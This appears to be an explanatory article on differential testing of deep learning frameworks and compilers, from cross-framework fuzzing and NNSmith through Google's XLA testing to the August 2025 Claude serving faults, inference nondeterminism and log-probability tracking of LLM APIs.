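In one of the paper's examples, a function common at the end of classifiers gave different results after its model was converted from TensorFlow to PyTorch through the ONNX format. Nine of ten outputs differed by more than the test allowed, by up to 0.039 against relative and absolute tolerances of 10⁻⁴. The fault is that the converter silently changed 16-bit numbers to 64-bit ones. The differences themselves could be ordinary rounding if the outputs were between 64 and 128, where 16-bit numbers are about 0.06 apart.

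Some differences do not count as bugs, such as those caused by an argument that makes no sense or by frameworks relying on different numerical libraries. A TensorFlow developer said that the CPU and GPU versions of a function could reasonably return different gradients if the user supplied an invalid intermediate result. TensorScope searches for faults in converters and differences between implementations, but according to its paper, some of those differences are unavoidable. For example, if the CPU computes a × b / N and the GPU computes a / N × b, the results are rounded differently.

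Deng, Meng and colleagues found 257 bugs, 230 of them new, and developers acknowledged all of them. Of these, 177 were crashes, which can be detected without a comparison. More than half of the other 80 involved precision, and about a third involved special values. The researchers also exploited faulty conversions to reduce the accuracy of three models by 2.3% to 3.5%.

*Testing Deep Learning Library APIs via Cross-Framework Differential Fuzzing* (Duan, Dong and colleagues, 2026) presents *XAMT*, which matches functions using a hand-checked list of equivalent names and does not need converters. For example, PyTorch's "clamp" and TensorFlow's "clip_by_value" both limit numbers to a range. A similar list matches the arguments. XAMT then runs each candidate pair on an ordinary input and keeps groups whose members all agree. It matched 2,563 functions in seven frameworks, up from 839 in five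 for an earlier version, *Xamt* (2025).

This check removes many bad matches, though passing it doesn't prove that the functions are equivalent on other inputs. Without it, XAMT reported 194 possible bugs instead of 109. The check could also discard a pair because of a real bug. Duan and colleagues examined all 184 pairs that ran normally but gave different results, and found no convincing bug among them.

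The comparator first checks that outputs have the same shape and have NaN and infinity in the same places. It then allows the remaining numbers to differ by up to 0.001. Duan and colleagues tested this tolerance on the 68 output differences they had already found. All 68 remained at 0.0001 and 60 remained at 0.01, so most of their findings are not borderline. The test does not show how many more differences a stricter tolerance would have found. An absolute tolerance can also miss large relative differences between small outputs. For example, it treats 0.0001 and 0.0009 as equal, though one is nine times the other.

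Most of the bugs the researchers describe involve extreme or special values. TensorFlow's inverse error function, used in statistics, returned infinity for the largest 32-bit number below 1, where the correct answer is about 3.83. In Keras, a check of whether infinity is close to infinity returned false. To decide which library was wrong, they checked the documentation and, where possible, results from the numerical libraries NumPy and SciPy, rather than treating the majority result as proof.

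XAMT reported 109 possible bugs, which the final review reduced to 72 separate cases, four of them crashes. Developers have confirmed 25 and fixed 23 of those, while 41 reports are still waiting for a decision, including all 27 for MindSpore. The paper does not give a false positive rate, and some of the 37 possible bugs that did not become separate cases may have been duplicates rather than false positives.

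Duan and colleagues also provide direct evidence that backends share faults. They reran 60 of the inputs that had exposed differences between frameworks. Of these, 50 could run on both CPU and GPU, and the two agreed every time, so comparing them would have missed all 50 cases. Because these inputs all came from comparing frameworks, the result does not show which bugs comparing backends does find. They also ran FreeFuzz and DeepREL on the affected functions that each supports, using the tools' own inputs. FreeFuzz found 2 of 15 bugs and DeepREL found 1 of 11.

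Different frameworks are not always independent either. XAMT ran Keras with TensorFlow as its backend, so agreement between the two is weak evidence that a result is correct. The method also works only for functions that have a counterpart in another framework. XAMT matched 293 TensorFlow functions, far fewer than DeepREL's 1,902.

### Test programs written by language models

Language models can reach more functions because their training data includes many programs that use these libraries, from which they have learned many of the rules for valid calls, such as which array shapes fit together. *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Fuzzers* (2022) introduced TitanFuzz, which uses a language model to write short programs that call a given function and then to vary them. The programs can call several functions in sequence, so they can also reveal bugs that appear only when functions are combined.

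TitanFuzz covered 1,329 PyTorch and 2,215 TensorFlow functions and found 65 bugs, of which developers had confirmed 41 as new. The paper says it covered 24% more PyTorch functions and 91% more TensorFlow functions than the best earlier tools. Compared with the 1,902 TensorFlow functions that DeepREL reported, however, the gain is only 16%. These are the numbers of TensorFlow functions that the different tools reached:

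| Tool | What it runs | TensorFlow functions |
|---|---|---|
| LEMON | Whole models | 35 |
| CRADLE | Whole models | 59 |
| Muffin | Whole models | 79 |
| FreeFuzz | Single functions | 688 |
| DeepREL | Pairs of functions | 1,902 |
| TitanFuzz | Programs written by a language model | 2,215 |

The tools used different versions of TensorFlow, so small differences mean little.

FuzzGPT, from *Large Language Models are Edge-Case Fuzzers* (2023), gives programs that triggered bugs in the past to a language model and has it write new ones with similar features. It aims to test unusual behaviour, since a model that imitates ordinary code will mostly write ordinary code. FeatureFuzz later used old bug reports in a similar way to test GCC.

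Better test programs do not solve the oracle problem. According to Duan and colleagues, tools like TitanFuzz and FuzzGPT generally look for errors or compare results within one library, so they can miss a fault that its backends share. Yang, Tu and colleagues suggest combining better test programs with the gradient checks in ∇Fuzz.

*MirrorFuzz* (Ou, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model together with bugs that frameworks share. Comparing frameworks with each other can miss such bugs.

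## Google's XLA compiler: differential testing in production

CRADLE and FreeFuzz both test libraries that run a network one function at a time. Large models usually run faster if a *machine learning compiler* translates the whole network first. The compiler takes a *computation graph*, in which each node is an operation and each connection carries an array of numbers. It rewrites the graph into a more efficient form and produces instructions for a particular chip. Google uses a compiler called XLA for its own AI chips, TPUs.

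These compilers should produce a network that computes what the original graph describes, apart from rounding, so a tester can run the same network with and without compilation and compare the results. It is hard to make this comparison work on very large graphs and to find the cause when the results differ.

### Why fusion hides errors

Suppose a network multiplies a million numbers by weights, adds a constant to each, and replaces the negative results with 0. A library that runs one function at a time writes the million results to main memory after each of the first two steps and reads them back for the next. Main memory is slow, so these transfers can take longer than the arithmetic.

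A compiler avoids them by *fusing* the three operations into one *kernel*, a single program that runs on the chip. The kernel loads a small block of the array, called a *tile*, into fast memory on the chip, performs all three operations on it, and writes only the final result to main memory. On a TPU, the intermediate values exist only briefly in *registers*, the small storage cells next to the arithmetic units, so there is no stored array of the addition's results to check for errors.

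*XLA from the Trenches* (Cano, Saadat et al., 2026) describes how Google tests XLA for TPUs. A crash during compilation is the easiest failure to handle, because the error message identifies the step that failed. A crash or hang on the chip is harder to trace but still obvious. The worst case is a silent miscompilation, which can look like an unstable training run or a slightly worse model, as with the XLA fault that affected Anthropic's Claude in 2025.

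XLA already had more than 40,000 test definitions, which expand to nearly 200,000 cases and well over a million runs on different hardware, but silent bugs still got past them. There are far too many possible combinations of fused operations, array shapes and tile sizes to list, and some errors become visible only after a long training run, which takes too much compute to repeat as a routine test.

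### NNSmith: valid graphs and valid numbers

*NNSmith* (Liu, Tan and colleagues, 2022) had already applied Csmith's idea of generating random but valid programs to computation graphs. Two operations chosen at random usually don't fit together. For example, a node that reshapes an array to 62 × 62 × 2 needs an input with exactly 7,688 numbers.

Some earlier tools cut or padded arrays to make their shapes fit, but this can hide bugs. TVM, another machine learning compiler, crashed on a graph that added an array of shape 1 × 1 × 48 to a convolution's output of shape 1 × 2 × 1 × 48. The addition is valid because the smaller array can be stretched to match the larger one. The crash disappeared when the smaller array was replaced with one of shape 1 × 1 × 1, or with a larger one cut to the shape of the convolution's output.

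NNSmith has a short specification for each operation that gives the conditions on the operation's inputs and a formula for the shape of its output. Liu and colleagues could write 59 of the 73 specifications in four lines of code or fewer. When NNSmith adds an operation to a graph, it passes all the conditions to a *constraint solver*, a program that looks for numbers satisfying a set of equations and inequalities.

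NNSmith's solver tends to return the smallest numbers allowed, which would make most dimensions 1. NNSmith therefore picks a random range for each dimension (1, 2–3, 4–7 and so on) and adds it to the solver's conditions. If the solver finds no solution, NNSmith drops half of these added conditions at random and tries again.

A valid graph can still produce NaN or infinity at some step. With PyTorch's default random weights, this happened in 56.8% of NNSmith's 20-operation graphs. Correct compilers may handle these values differently, so a disagreement would not show a fault. Checking only the final output can miss them, because an operation that returns the position of the largest number in a list gives an ordinary whole number even if the list contains NaN.

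NNSmith searches for inputs and weights that avoid the problem. It writes each operation's safe range as a condition f(x) ≤ 0 and measures how badly the current numbers violate it:

L = Σ max(f(x), 0)

It then uses gradients to adjust the inputs and weights so that L falls. For example, suppose a graph computes √(w·x) with w = −0.5 and x = 2. The square root needs w·x ≥ 0, so f = −w·x and L = 1. The gradient of L is −x = −2 for w and −w = 0.5 for x. A step of size 0.5 against the gradient changes w to 0.5 and x to 1.75, and the graph now computes √0.875, a valid number. On graphs with ten operations, the search succeeded 98% of the time and took 3.5 milliseconds on average, compared with 83 milliseconds to generate the graph.

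NNSmith compares the compiled model's output with PyTorch's output for the same model. If the outputs differ, it recompiles the model without optimization. If the two compiled versions also give different outputs, the bug is in the optimizer.

Liu and colleagues found 72 new bugs in seven months, of which developers confirmed 58 and fixed 51. Forty were in TVM, 12 in Microsoft's ONNXRuntime, 10 in Nvidia's TensorRT, and 10 in the PyTorch code that exports models to the ONNX format. Of the bugs in the compilers' rewriting steps, 86% needed more than one operation to trigger, so tools such as FreeFuzz that test single functions would probably miss them.

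Only 17 of the 72 were wrong results, and the rest were crashes. In one of the wrong results, TVM simplified

(⌊(x mod y) / i⌋ · i) mod z to (x mod y) mod z

which drops the rounding in the middle. With x = 7, y = 10, i = 4 and z = 5, the original gives 4 and the simplified version gives 2.

Rounding also caused a few false alarms. The sigmoid function maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. For a large input, the optimized version may return exactly 1 while the reference returns a number just below it. If the next operation rounds down, the results become 1 and 0. Liu and colleagues used a high tolerance and filtered out graphs with such patterns.

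### Tests from Google's own workloads

NNSmith generated graphs of ten operations by default. Cano and colleagues sampled about 200,000 graphs that Google runs in production, and more than 40% had over 10,000 nodes, even counting each fused kernel as one node. Some kernels contained thousands of operations. Google's engineers started with small random graphs and later added tests based on production graphs.

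XLA's random generator, inspired partly by Csmith, works backwards from the output. It picks a shape and number type for the result, chooses an operation that can produce it, and then generates suitable inputs for that operation in the same way. An engineer can fix part of the graph and generate the rest at random, or allow only a few operations, which is useful for testing a new compiler step. The generated graphs run quickly, but they seldom put as much pressure on memory as a real model or combine operations in the same ways.

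For realistic tests, the engineers used a system that Google already ran every day to make its models faster. This *autotuner* takes the most important fused kernels from production, compiles each with many tile sizes, and measures their speed on real TPUs. Cano and colleagues also compared the outputs. If a kernel's results with the default settings and with another tile size differ by more than a strict tolerance, at least one version is wrong. They later varied other compiler settings in the same way.

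The check adds almost no work, because the autotuner has to run every version anyway. It also tests settings that no customer uses yet, the fastest of which may later become the default. Like Orion, the check cannot detect an error that occurs with every setting.

### Agents that write tests and draft fixes

The autotuner's settings do not reach every part of the compiler, and engineers still had to investigate and fix each bug. Google now uses groups of AI agents to test more of the compiler and to investigate and fix bugs. Some agents read the compiler's source code and write test generators for particular compilation steps. They run most tests on a simulator and reserve the real chips for confirming bugs.

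Other agents check whether a disagreement comes from an invalid test. For example, XLA has an operation that adds up an array from a given starting value, which must be 0 because the compiler may split the array into parts and use the starting value in each. With a starting value of 10, the sum of 1, 2, 3 and 4 would be 20 in one pass, but 13 + 17 = 30 if the compiler splits the array in half. The difference isn't a bug, because the test is invalid, like a C program with undefined behaviour. When an agent finds such a case, another corrects the test generator.

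Tests that start in the middle of the compiler have a similar problem, because they can give a step code that the earlier steps would never produce. An agent that finds a bug this way has to write an ordinary program that triggers it.

For each confirmed bug, an agent shortens the failing program and writes a small fix, with a test that fails before the fix and passes after it. Agents estimate how serious the bug is by adding a check to the faulty code and compiling typical production models to see whether any reach that code. A separate group of agents then looks for errors in the fix. People choose the targets, and a maintainer must approve every change.

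Without guidance, the agents mostly reported crashes, so the engineers had to direct them towards silent errors. The engineers also found that a small fix was better than a thorough one, because a maintainer could confirm the bug within seconds from a short test, then accept the fix or ask for a different design.

### What the campaign found

Cano and colleagues report that the campaign has led to more than 142 compiler bugs being resolved, with 103 more findings under review. These are Google's own counts, and because much of the work was internal, outsiders cannot check most of the reports as they can for GCC or LLVM. The paper does not report how many bugs came from each source of tests or how many reports were false.

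Of the defects that the automated campaigns found and engineers fixed, 43% were in the lowest layer, which turns operations into instructions for the TPU's main cores. Another 25% were in the steps that simplify the graph, and 14% were in code that converts between number formats or imitates formats that the chip lacks. The rest were in code for a second type of core (10%) and in special-purpose kernels (8%). Most were silent errors, partly because the engineers had told the agents to look for those, so this sample doesn't show how common silent errors are among all XLA bugs.

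Many of the errors are simple once found. One program writes a single value to position 5 of a 300-element array and gives the position as an 8-bit number. XLA compared the position with a list of positions from 0 to 299, also stored in 8 bits. Numbers that differ by 256 are stored identically in 8 bits, so position 261 also matched and the program overwrote it. The fix was to store the positions in 32 bits.

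In another case, a program converts 1.75 to a whole number, which gives 1, and then computes running totals of four copies of the 1. The correct totals are 1, 2, 3, 4. XLA ignored the conversion and returned totals that began 1.75, 3.5.

### Narrowing a large graph to one kernel

CRADLE recorded the output of every layer to find where an error began. Google's engineers first narrow the search to one fused kernel and then look inside it.

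XLA's isolation tool splits the graph into separate pieces, mostly single kernels, and removes duplicates. It runs each piece on a TPU and compares the output with that of an unfused version on the same chip. If the outputs differ, it also runs the piece on a *reference evaluator*, a slow but simple program that carries out the operations on an ordinary processor. It reports the piece only if the original output differs from the evaluator's too. Running the evaluator only after a first mismatch saves time, but the tool misses any error that the fused and unfused versions share.

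Random inputs to each piece cause the same trouble as in NNSmith. They can produce NaN, which doesn't equal itself and so looks like a disagreement, or infinity in both versions, which looks like agreement and can hide a bug. Google's tool works out a safe range for each value in a single pass from the output back to the inputs, rather than searching for good inputs.

Suppose a piece adds up the square roots of 1,000 inputs in a 16-bit format whose largest value is 65,504. The total stays in range if each square root is at most about 65, which means each input is at most about 4,200. Negative numbers have no real square root, so the tool picks random inputs between 0 and about 4,200.

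Some infinities are deliberate, such as the minus infinity constants that make language models ignore certain words. When a piece still produces infinity or NaN, the tool traces the value to see whether it came from such a constant or from ordinary arithmetic.

TPUs approximate functions such as exponentials and logarithms, and they replace extremely small numbers with 0. The reference evaluator now does the same, so that these differences don't look like bugs. If a kernel fills only part of its output array, the tool compares only that part, because the rest contains whatever was in memory before.

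Google has published the isolation tool as part of the open-source XLA project. OpenXLA's *HLO Isolation User Guide* gives the tool's default error bounds as 0.01 absolute and 0.1 relative. These are looser than those in PyTorch's comparison, which requires agreement to five digits. A 5% error in a number below 0.2 is within both of the tool's bounds.

### Reading values inside the kernel

Once the tool has found a faulty kernel, an engineer needs to know which of its operations is wrong. The engineer can split the kernel and store the intermediate values, but the bug often disappears because a split kernel uses different tiles, registers and memory transfers.

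Cano and colleagues give an example from *quantization-aware training*, which prepares a model to run with low-precision numbers. The program rounds a 32-bit number x to 16 bits, converts it back, and subtracts the result from the original:

r = x − f32(f16(x))

Here f16 and f32 convert a number to 16 and 32 bits, and r is the rounding error. For x = 0.1, the nearest 16-bit number is about 0.0999756, so r should be about 0.0000244.

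The fused kernel returned exactly 0 for every input. The optimized graph still contained both conversions, so an engineer reading it would have seen nothing wrong. XLA normally keeps intermediate values in 32-bit registers, and it generated instructions that skipped both conversions and computed x − x. Skipping them is often harmless because the 32-bit value is more accurate, but this program depended on the rounding they introduce.

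Splitting the kernel forces the chip to write the 16-bit value to main memory, which rounds it, so the subtraction gives the correct answer. An automatic reducer that tried to isolate the operations by splitting them would reject every such step because the failure would disappear.

Google's tool keeps the kernel whole. It stops the TPU core at the start of the kernel, steps through the instructions, and reads the result of each operation from the registers. It compares these with the reference evaluator's results for the same operations and reports where they first differ. Storing every intermediate value of a large graph would fill the memory, so the tool can first record only the minimum, maximum, mean and standard deviation of each array, which take a total of 16 bytes per array. It then saves full arrays only around the point where the results start to differ.

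In the rounding example, the kernel stood out because all 131,072 of its outputs were 0, a relative error of 100%, while the surrounding matrix multiplications had only small rounding differences. The registers showed that both conversions had left x unchanged. When the engineers made the compiler round to 16 bits in that kernel alone, the outputs matched the reference exactly.

### False alarms and doubtful developers

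Google's early tests produced far more false alarms than real bugs. Most came from inputs outside an operation's valid range, uninitialized memory and ordinary rounding. Cano and colleagues concluded that "even a 5% false-positive rate is fatal to developer adoption". Engineers who spend hours on a reported miscompilation, only to find a fault in the test, soon ignore later reports. So the team investigated every false alarm as thoroughly as a compiler bug, and put as much work into the safe input ranges and the reference evaluator as into generating tests.

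The 5% figure is a judgement from experience, and the paper doesn't define it precisely. If it means that one report in 20 is false, it is much lower than the rates of research tools such as DeepREL (31%) and ∇Fuzz (19%), whose creators could sort the results before they contacted developers. If it means that the tool wrongly flags 5% of correct kernels, a run over 1,000 correct kernels and one faulty one would produce about 50 false reports and at most one real one.

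Developers also doubted bugs that appeared only in random programs or with unusual settings, until they saw one cause serious trouble. The daily autotuning check flagged a wrong result in kernels that combine a convolution with a sum. These kernels visit some parts of the output more than once and should add to the total on each later visit. To save a few bytes, the compiler sometimes left out the record of which parts the kernel had already visited, so a later visit overwrote the total. If the visits contributed 3 and 4, the result was 4 instead of 7.

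A few days later, a compiler update began to fuse a customer's model in this way, and the customer's evaluation scores fell by a factor of 100. The engineers already had the test's report of the bug but had not finished the fix. When the test found a related bug, they gave it priority. That fix was already on its way when another customer reported that its search system was losing about 30% of its top results, so the engineers could restore the results immediately.

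Developers often ignore bug reports that consist of raw logs, even when the reports are correct. Google's system turns each failure into a small, self-contained test that a developer can check quickly and an AI agent can use to write a fix.

### How many known bugs do the tools catch?

Google's counts don't show how many silent bugs its tests missed. In *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how many such bugs five research tools missed in a different compiler, which PyTorch users run by calling torch.compile. Of 296 PyTorch problems that the developers had marked as high priority in the year to April 2025, 57 were wrong outputs from this compiler. One of them stopped the language model OLMo from training properly.

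The researchers searched two years of PyTorch's public bug reports and found 116 silent bugs that developers had confirmed and fixed. They kept the 77 they could reproduce and match to a specific fix. They ran each tool with its default settings on PyTorch versions 2.0 to 2.7 and collected the tests that produced wrong outputs. A tool received credit for a bug if at least one of its tests failed on the compiler just before the fix and passed just after it. Chen and colleagues used a similar method to identify which GCC bug each program triggered.

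Together, the five tools caught 26 of the 77 bugs, or 34%. NNSmith caught four. NeuRI, which learns the rules for valid operations from examples, and WhiteFox, which uses a language model to read the optimizer's code, caught 12 each. The results differ greatly by type of bug:

| Where the bug was | Known bugs | Caught by at least one tool |
|---|---|---|
| Operations and code generation | 33 | 17 |
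| Memory | 22 | 6 |
| Capturing the graph | 15 | 0 |
| Other | 7 | 3 |

Supporting more operations would not have been enough for the tools to catch most of the bugs they missed. Of the 16 missed bugs in operations, 13 could be triggered by a single operation that at least one tool already used, given an extreme number or an unusual setting. Most of the missed memory bugs appeared only when a program changed an array through a second variable that shares its memory, in combinations that the tools did not generate.

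Bugs in capturing the graph have a different cause. A PyTorch model is an ordinary Python program, so the compiler has to follow the program's steps to work out the graph. It then stores the compiled result and reuses it while certain conditions hold. If those conditions are incomplete, the compiler can reuse a result that is no longer valid.

In one of Li and colleagues' examples, a model counts how often it has run and returns the next number from the list 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7. Six runs of the compiled model returned 2, 3, 4, 5, 5, 5. The tools normally run a compiled model once and compare the result, so they miss this bug because the first run is correct. Four of the 15 missed bugs, including this one, needed a different test procedure. The others involved Python features or settings changes that the tools' models rarely include.

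The 34% figure is not a general measure of the tools because it covers only bugs that people had already noticed and fixed, and excludes crashes, which made up most of what NNSmith originally found. It is also hard to apply to Google's system, which tests XLA with real kernels. XLA receives a finished graph, so it has little that corresponds to the part of PyTorch's compiler where the tools caught nothing.

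Li and colleagues used what they had learned to build AlignGuard, which has a language model turn each past bug into rules for changing PyTorch's existing tests. It found 23 new silent bugs. Developers confirmed all of them and marked 14 as high priority. In *Demystifying Deep Learning Compiler Frontend Bugs*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026) similarly used a language model to write tests for the graph-capturing part alone. These led to 23 more bugs, 15 of them confirmed. Of the 123 past bugs in their study, 88 were crashes and only 28 were silent inconsistencies, but people are more likely to report a crash.

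### When earlier runs change the result

Giving two systems the same input is more complicated when a compiler stores results between runs. Its output can depend on earlier runs, so they are effectively part of the input. *Stateful Testing for Deep Learning Compilers* (Ge, Qian and colleagues, 2026) presents Rondo, a tool that generates sequences of runs. Between runs, Rondo may change the input's shape, update a weight or switch the model from training to ordinary use.

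Rondo runs each sequence in three ways: without compilation, with the compiler's stored results cleared before every run, and with those results kept. In one PyTorch bug, a program adds 6 and 3 and correctly gets 9, then calls a function with the same code structure that multiplies them. The compiled program returns 9 again if the stored results are kept, but returns 18 if they are cleared, as does the uncompiled program. Together, these results show that the bug comes from reusing an old result. Comparing only compiled and uncompiled runs would show the error but not its cause.

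To confirm such a bug, Rondo repeats the failing run with the stored results kept and then with them cleared. It keeps the inputs and the model's state the same in both runs, because a model's output is supposed to change when its weights do. Rondo also compares gradients, because one of the bugs gave correct outputs but no gradients, which would prevent the model from learning.

Ge and colleagues found 117 bugs in PyTorch, JAX, TensorFlow and MindSpore, of which 35 depended on earlier runs. They reported 39 to developers, who confirmed 35. By their count, 99.26% of Rondo's alarms were correct. Rondo also tries to shorten each failing sequence, and it shortened 44 of the 117 by about 83% on average.

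Comparing outputs can also miss faults when every output looks normal. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Compiler-Platform Interaction Bugs in Deep Learning Pipelines via Cross-Layer Constraints*, examined 1,022 test cases that compiled and ran without error under GeneSys, a compiler for specialized AI hardware. In 691 of them, the compiler had miscalculated the size of an array because the number was too large for its format, and the program overflowed its memory. Their tool, XCheck, therefore adds checks inside the compiler, such as whether an output has the same height before and after a fusion step.

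## The faults in serving Claude in August 2025

Google tests XLA to find silent errors before they affect models. One error that got through affected Claude, Anthropic's language model, in August 2025. Two unrelated faults degraded Claude's answers in the same weeks, and Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes all three. The servers kept running and returned text that usually looked normal. Users began complaining in early August, but the complaints were hard to tell from the usual variation in feedback, and Anthropic didn't open an investigation until late in the month.

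### One model on three kinds of chip

Anthropic runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs, and each needs its own optimized code. The company holds these versions to what it calls strict equivalence standards, so that users get answers of the same quality from any of them. The three implementations share this specification, but "the same quality" is much looser than the C standard, and no simple comparator can check it.

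The first fault was a routing error. From 5 August, about 0.8% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model went to servers set up for an upcoming version that could read up to a million tokens at once. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spreads traffic across servers sent many more short requests to the wrong servers, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of requests were misrouted. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in this period had at least one message misrouted. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some users had a run of poor answers while others noticed nothing.

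The second fault began on 25 August, when Anthropic deployed a wrong setting to the TPU servers. An optimization occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. The answer to an English question might contain a Thai or Chinese word, and code might contain an obvious syntax error. The fault affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September, when Anthropic undid the change.

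The third fault, in the compiler, appeared when Anthropic deployed new code for choosing tokens on 25 or 26 August (the postmortem gives both dates). Anthropic confirmed it in Haiku 3.5 and thinks it may also have affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3.

### How the most probable token disappeared

Claude chooses each token by *top-p sampling*. The software takes the most probable tokens in order until their total probability reaches a threshold, typically 0.99 or 0.999, and ignores the rest. If five tokens have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3, 0.08, 0.015 and 0.005 and the threshold is 0.99, the software keeps the first four, which add up to 0.995, and ignores the fifth. The software has to sort the probabilities, and because Claude is too large for one chip, the sorting involves many chips.

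The trouble began with a mismatch between number formats. Claude computes its probabilities in bf16, a 16-bit format with only eight significant binary digits. The part of the TPU that does this work is built for 32-bit numbers, so the XLA compiler may convert some operations to 32 bits to make them faster. A setting that is on by default allows this.

Suppose two tokens have probabilities of 0.4010 and 0.4000. In the 16-bit format bf16, both round to about 0.4004, so they tie and the software may pick the second. In 32 bits, the first is still larger. Several steps of the sampling code must use the same token as the most probable, but when they ran at different precisions they sometimes used different ones. The sampling code could then exclude the most probable token.

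Losing the most probable token does far more damage than ordinary rounding error. If a model gives "Paris" a probability of 95% after "The capital of France is" and the software drops it, the next token has to come from those that share the remaining 5%.

In December 2024 Anthropic noticed that its TPU code occasionally dropped the most probable token when the temperature was zero, and added a workaround for that case. In August 2025 its engineers traced the problem to the compiler setting. XLA was working as designed, because the setting lets it use more precision than the program specifies. The engineers rewrote the sampling code to fix the precision mismatch and removed the workaround, which no longer seemed necessary.

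Removing the workaround exposed a different fault that it had accidentally hidden. The code used *approximate top-k*, a fast operation that finds the k most probable tokens and is allowed to make mistakes only among the least probable ones, where they do little harm. For certain model configurations and *batch sizes* (the number of requests that a server processes together), the operation sometimes returned completely wrong results and could lose the most probable token.

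The failures also depended on which operations ran before or after, and even on whether debugging tools were on, so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Anthropic's engineers eventually reduced the fault to a short program that returned correct results on a CPU, and sent it to the XLA engineers who had developed the algorithm. This was a differential test in which the CPU served as the reference, much as the reference evaluator does in Google's own tool.

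Anthropic switched to an exact top-k operation, which was much slower in the past than it is now, and moved some other operations to 32-bit precision. This correction also changes some outputs, because tokens close to the top-p threshold may now fall on the other side of it. Anthropic says that in rare cases users may benefit from adjusting the threshold.

### Why Anthropic's checks missed the faults

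Anthropic normally checks a change with benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance measurements. Engineers also try the model by hand and release changes to a small "canary" group first. According to the company, the evaluations did not capture what users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers well from an isolated mistake. A benchmark that checks only the final answer gives full credit to a solution with one strange word in the middle.

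Anthropic also says that it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. By a rough calculation, the routing error would have changed a benchmark score very little. If misrouted answers are correct 10 percentage points less often, misrouting 0.8% of requests lowers the overall score by 0.08 points, and misrouting 16%, as in the worst hour, lowers it by 1.6 points. A score of 80% on 1,000 questions has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so even the larger drop would barely stand out from the noise. A benchmark sent straight to the correct servers would show no change. A canary release has the same weakness, because it only helps if someone can measure a difference between the small group and everybody else.

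The diagnosis was also slow because each fault had different symptoms, at different rates, on different platforms. Together, the reports looked like random degradation. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's routine change to the routing.

Anthropic has since developed evaluations that more reliably tell working implementations from broken ones, and says it will run quality checks continuously on the live service. It added a test for unexpected characters to its release process and promised better tools for investigating user reports without weakening privacy.

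### Why the same prompt gives different text at temperature zero

A stricter check would send the same prompts to all three platforms at temperature zero and require identical text, as Csmith requires identical checksums. It would constantly report differences, though, because even a single healthy service does not always return the same text for the same prompt.

In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), the AI company Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to one of Alibaba's Qwen3 models 1,000 times at temperature zero and collected 1,000 tokens each time. The model gave 80 different answers, and the most common appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 went on to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York", and eight as "New York City".

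Thinking Machines Lab found that this variation does not come from parallel processors finishing in an unpredictable order and so adding numbers in a different order each time, as people often assume. A GPU that multiplies the same two matrices 1,000 times returns exactly the same result each time, and running a language model does not normally involve any operation whose order depends on which processor finishes first.

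The cause is the batch size. A server groups requests that arrive at about the same time, so the batch size depends on how busy the service is. To use the chip fully, the software splits its sums differently for different batch sizes, which changes the order of the additions and therefore the rounding. As a result, the same prompt can give different results depending on how many other people are using the service.

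The company's remedy is to do the additions in the same order for every batch size. At each step, a model combines information from all the earlier tokens. Ordinary software might divide 1,000 tokens into four parts of 250 when it has four processors to fill, and divide them differently at another time. The modified software always takes parts of 256 until fewer remain, which gives three parts of 256 and one of 232, however many processors are free. With this change, all 1,000 answers were identical, but the software was slower. On a smaller model, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the usual software, 55 with the first modified version and 42 after some improvement.

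Less than two weeks later, the developers of SGLang, a popular program for serving language models, had added the same method. LMSYS reports in *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) that, in 50 trials, some prompts gave up to 18 different outputs in normal mode, while every prompt gave only one in the new mode. The average slowdown was about 34% for the two faster versions. LMSYS recommends the new mode mainly for debugging. The mode did not yet support *mixture-of-experts* models, which send each token through only some parts of the network, or models divided among more than two GPUs.

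Exact comparison is therefore possible, but only between runs with the same model, software and type of chip. It would not have worked across the Trainium, GPU and TPU versions of Claude, because these chips add numbers in different orders by design, but it could have helped on the TPUs alone. The top-k fault appeared only at some batch sizes, and if correct software gives identical results at every batch size, any difference between batch sizes is a fault. Without such software, ordinary variation can hide a fault of this kind.

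Fixing the batch size does not make different serving programs agree. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) ran the same models at temperature zero on one type of GPU, one request at a time. A small version of the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 answered 78.5% of a set of school mathematics questions correctly on the reference software and 61.9% on Ollama. Each program scored the same in twelve repeated runs, so the gap was not random noise. Three other programs were within 0.3 points of the reference. Pape and colleagues traced such gaps to optimizations and to different default settings, including how each program adjusts token scores before choosing a token. Because their defaults differ, the programs don't share a specification.

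### Comparing token probabilities

Probabilities are easier to compare than text because rounding changes them only slightly. Some services return *log probabilities*, the logarithms of the probabilities of the most likely tokens. These also vary between requests, so Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues compare their averages in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025).

They send the single letter "x" to two services several times and ask for one token of output. For each candidate token i, they average its log probability on the first service, aᵢ, and on the second, bᵢ. The difference between the services is

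S = (1/n) Σᵢ |aᵢ − bᵢ|

where n is the number of tokens. If two tokens average −0.50 and −1.20 on one service and −0.52 and −1.16 on the other, S is 0.03. To find out whether this is more than noise, they pool all the measurements, divide them at random into two groups many times, and count how often a random division gives a larger S. If this rarely happens, the services probably differ.

In tests on 290 altered versions of five models, the method detected changes as small as a single step of further training. Checking a service every hour for a year would cost $0.14 at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $332 for a short multiple-choice benchmark, which was less sensitive. Chauvin and colleagues watched 189 services for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. No provider confirmed any of them; two replied that they could not share details, and two did not answer. The method cannot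 tell a fault from an intended update. It also needs log probabilities, which are returned by only 23% of the services that responded on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers.

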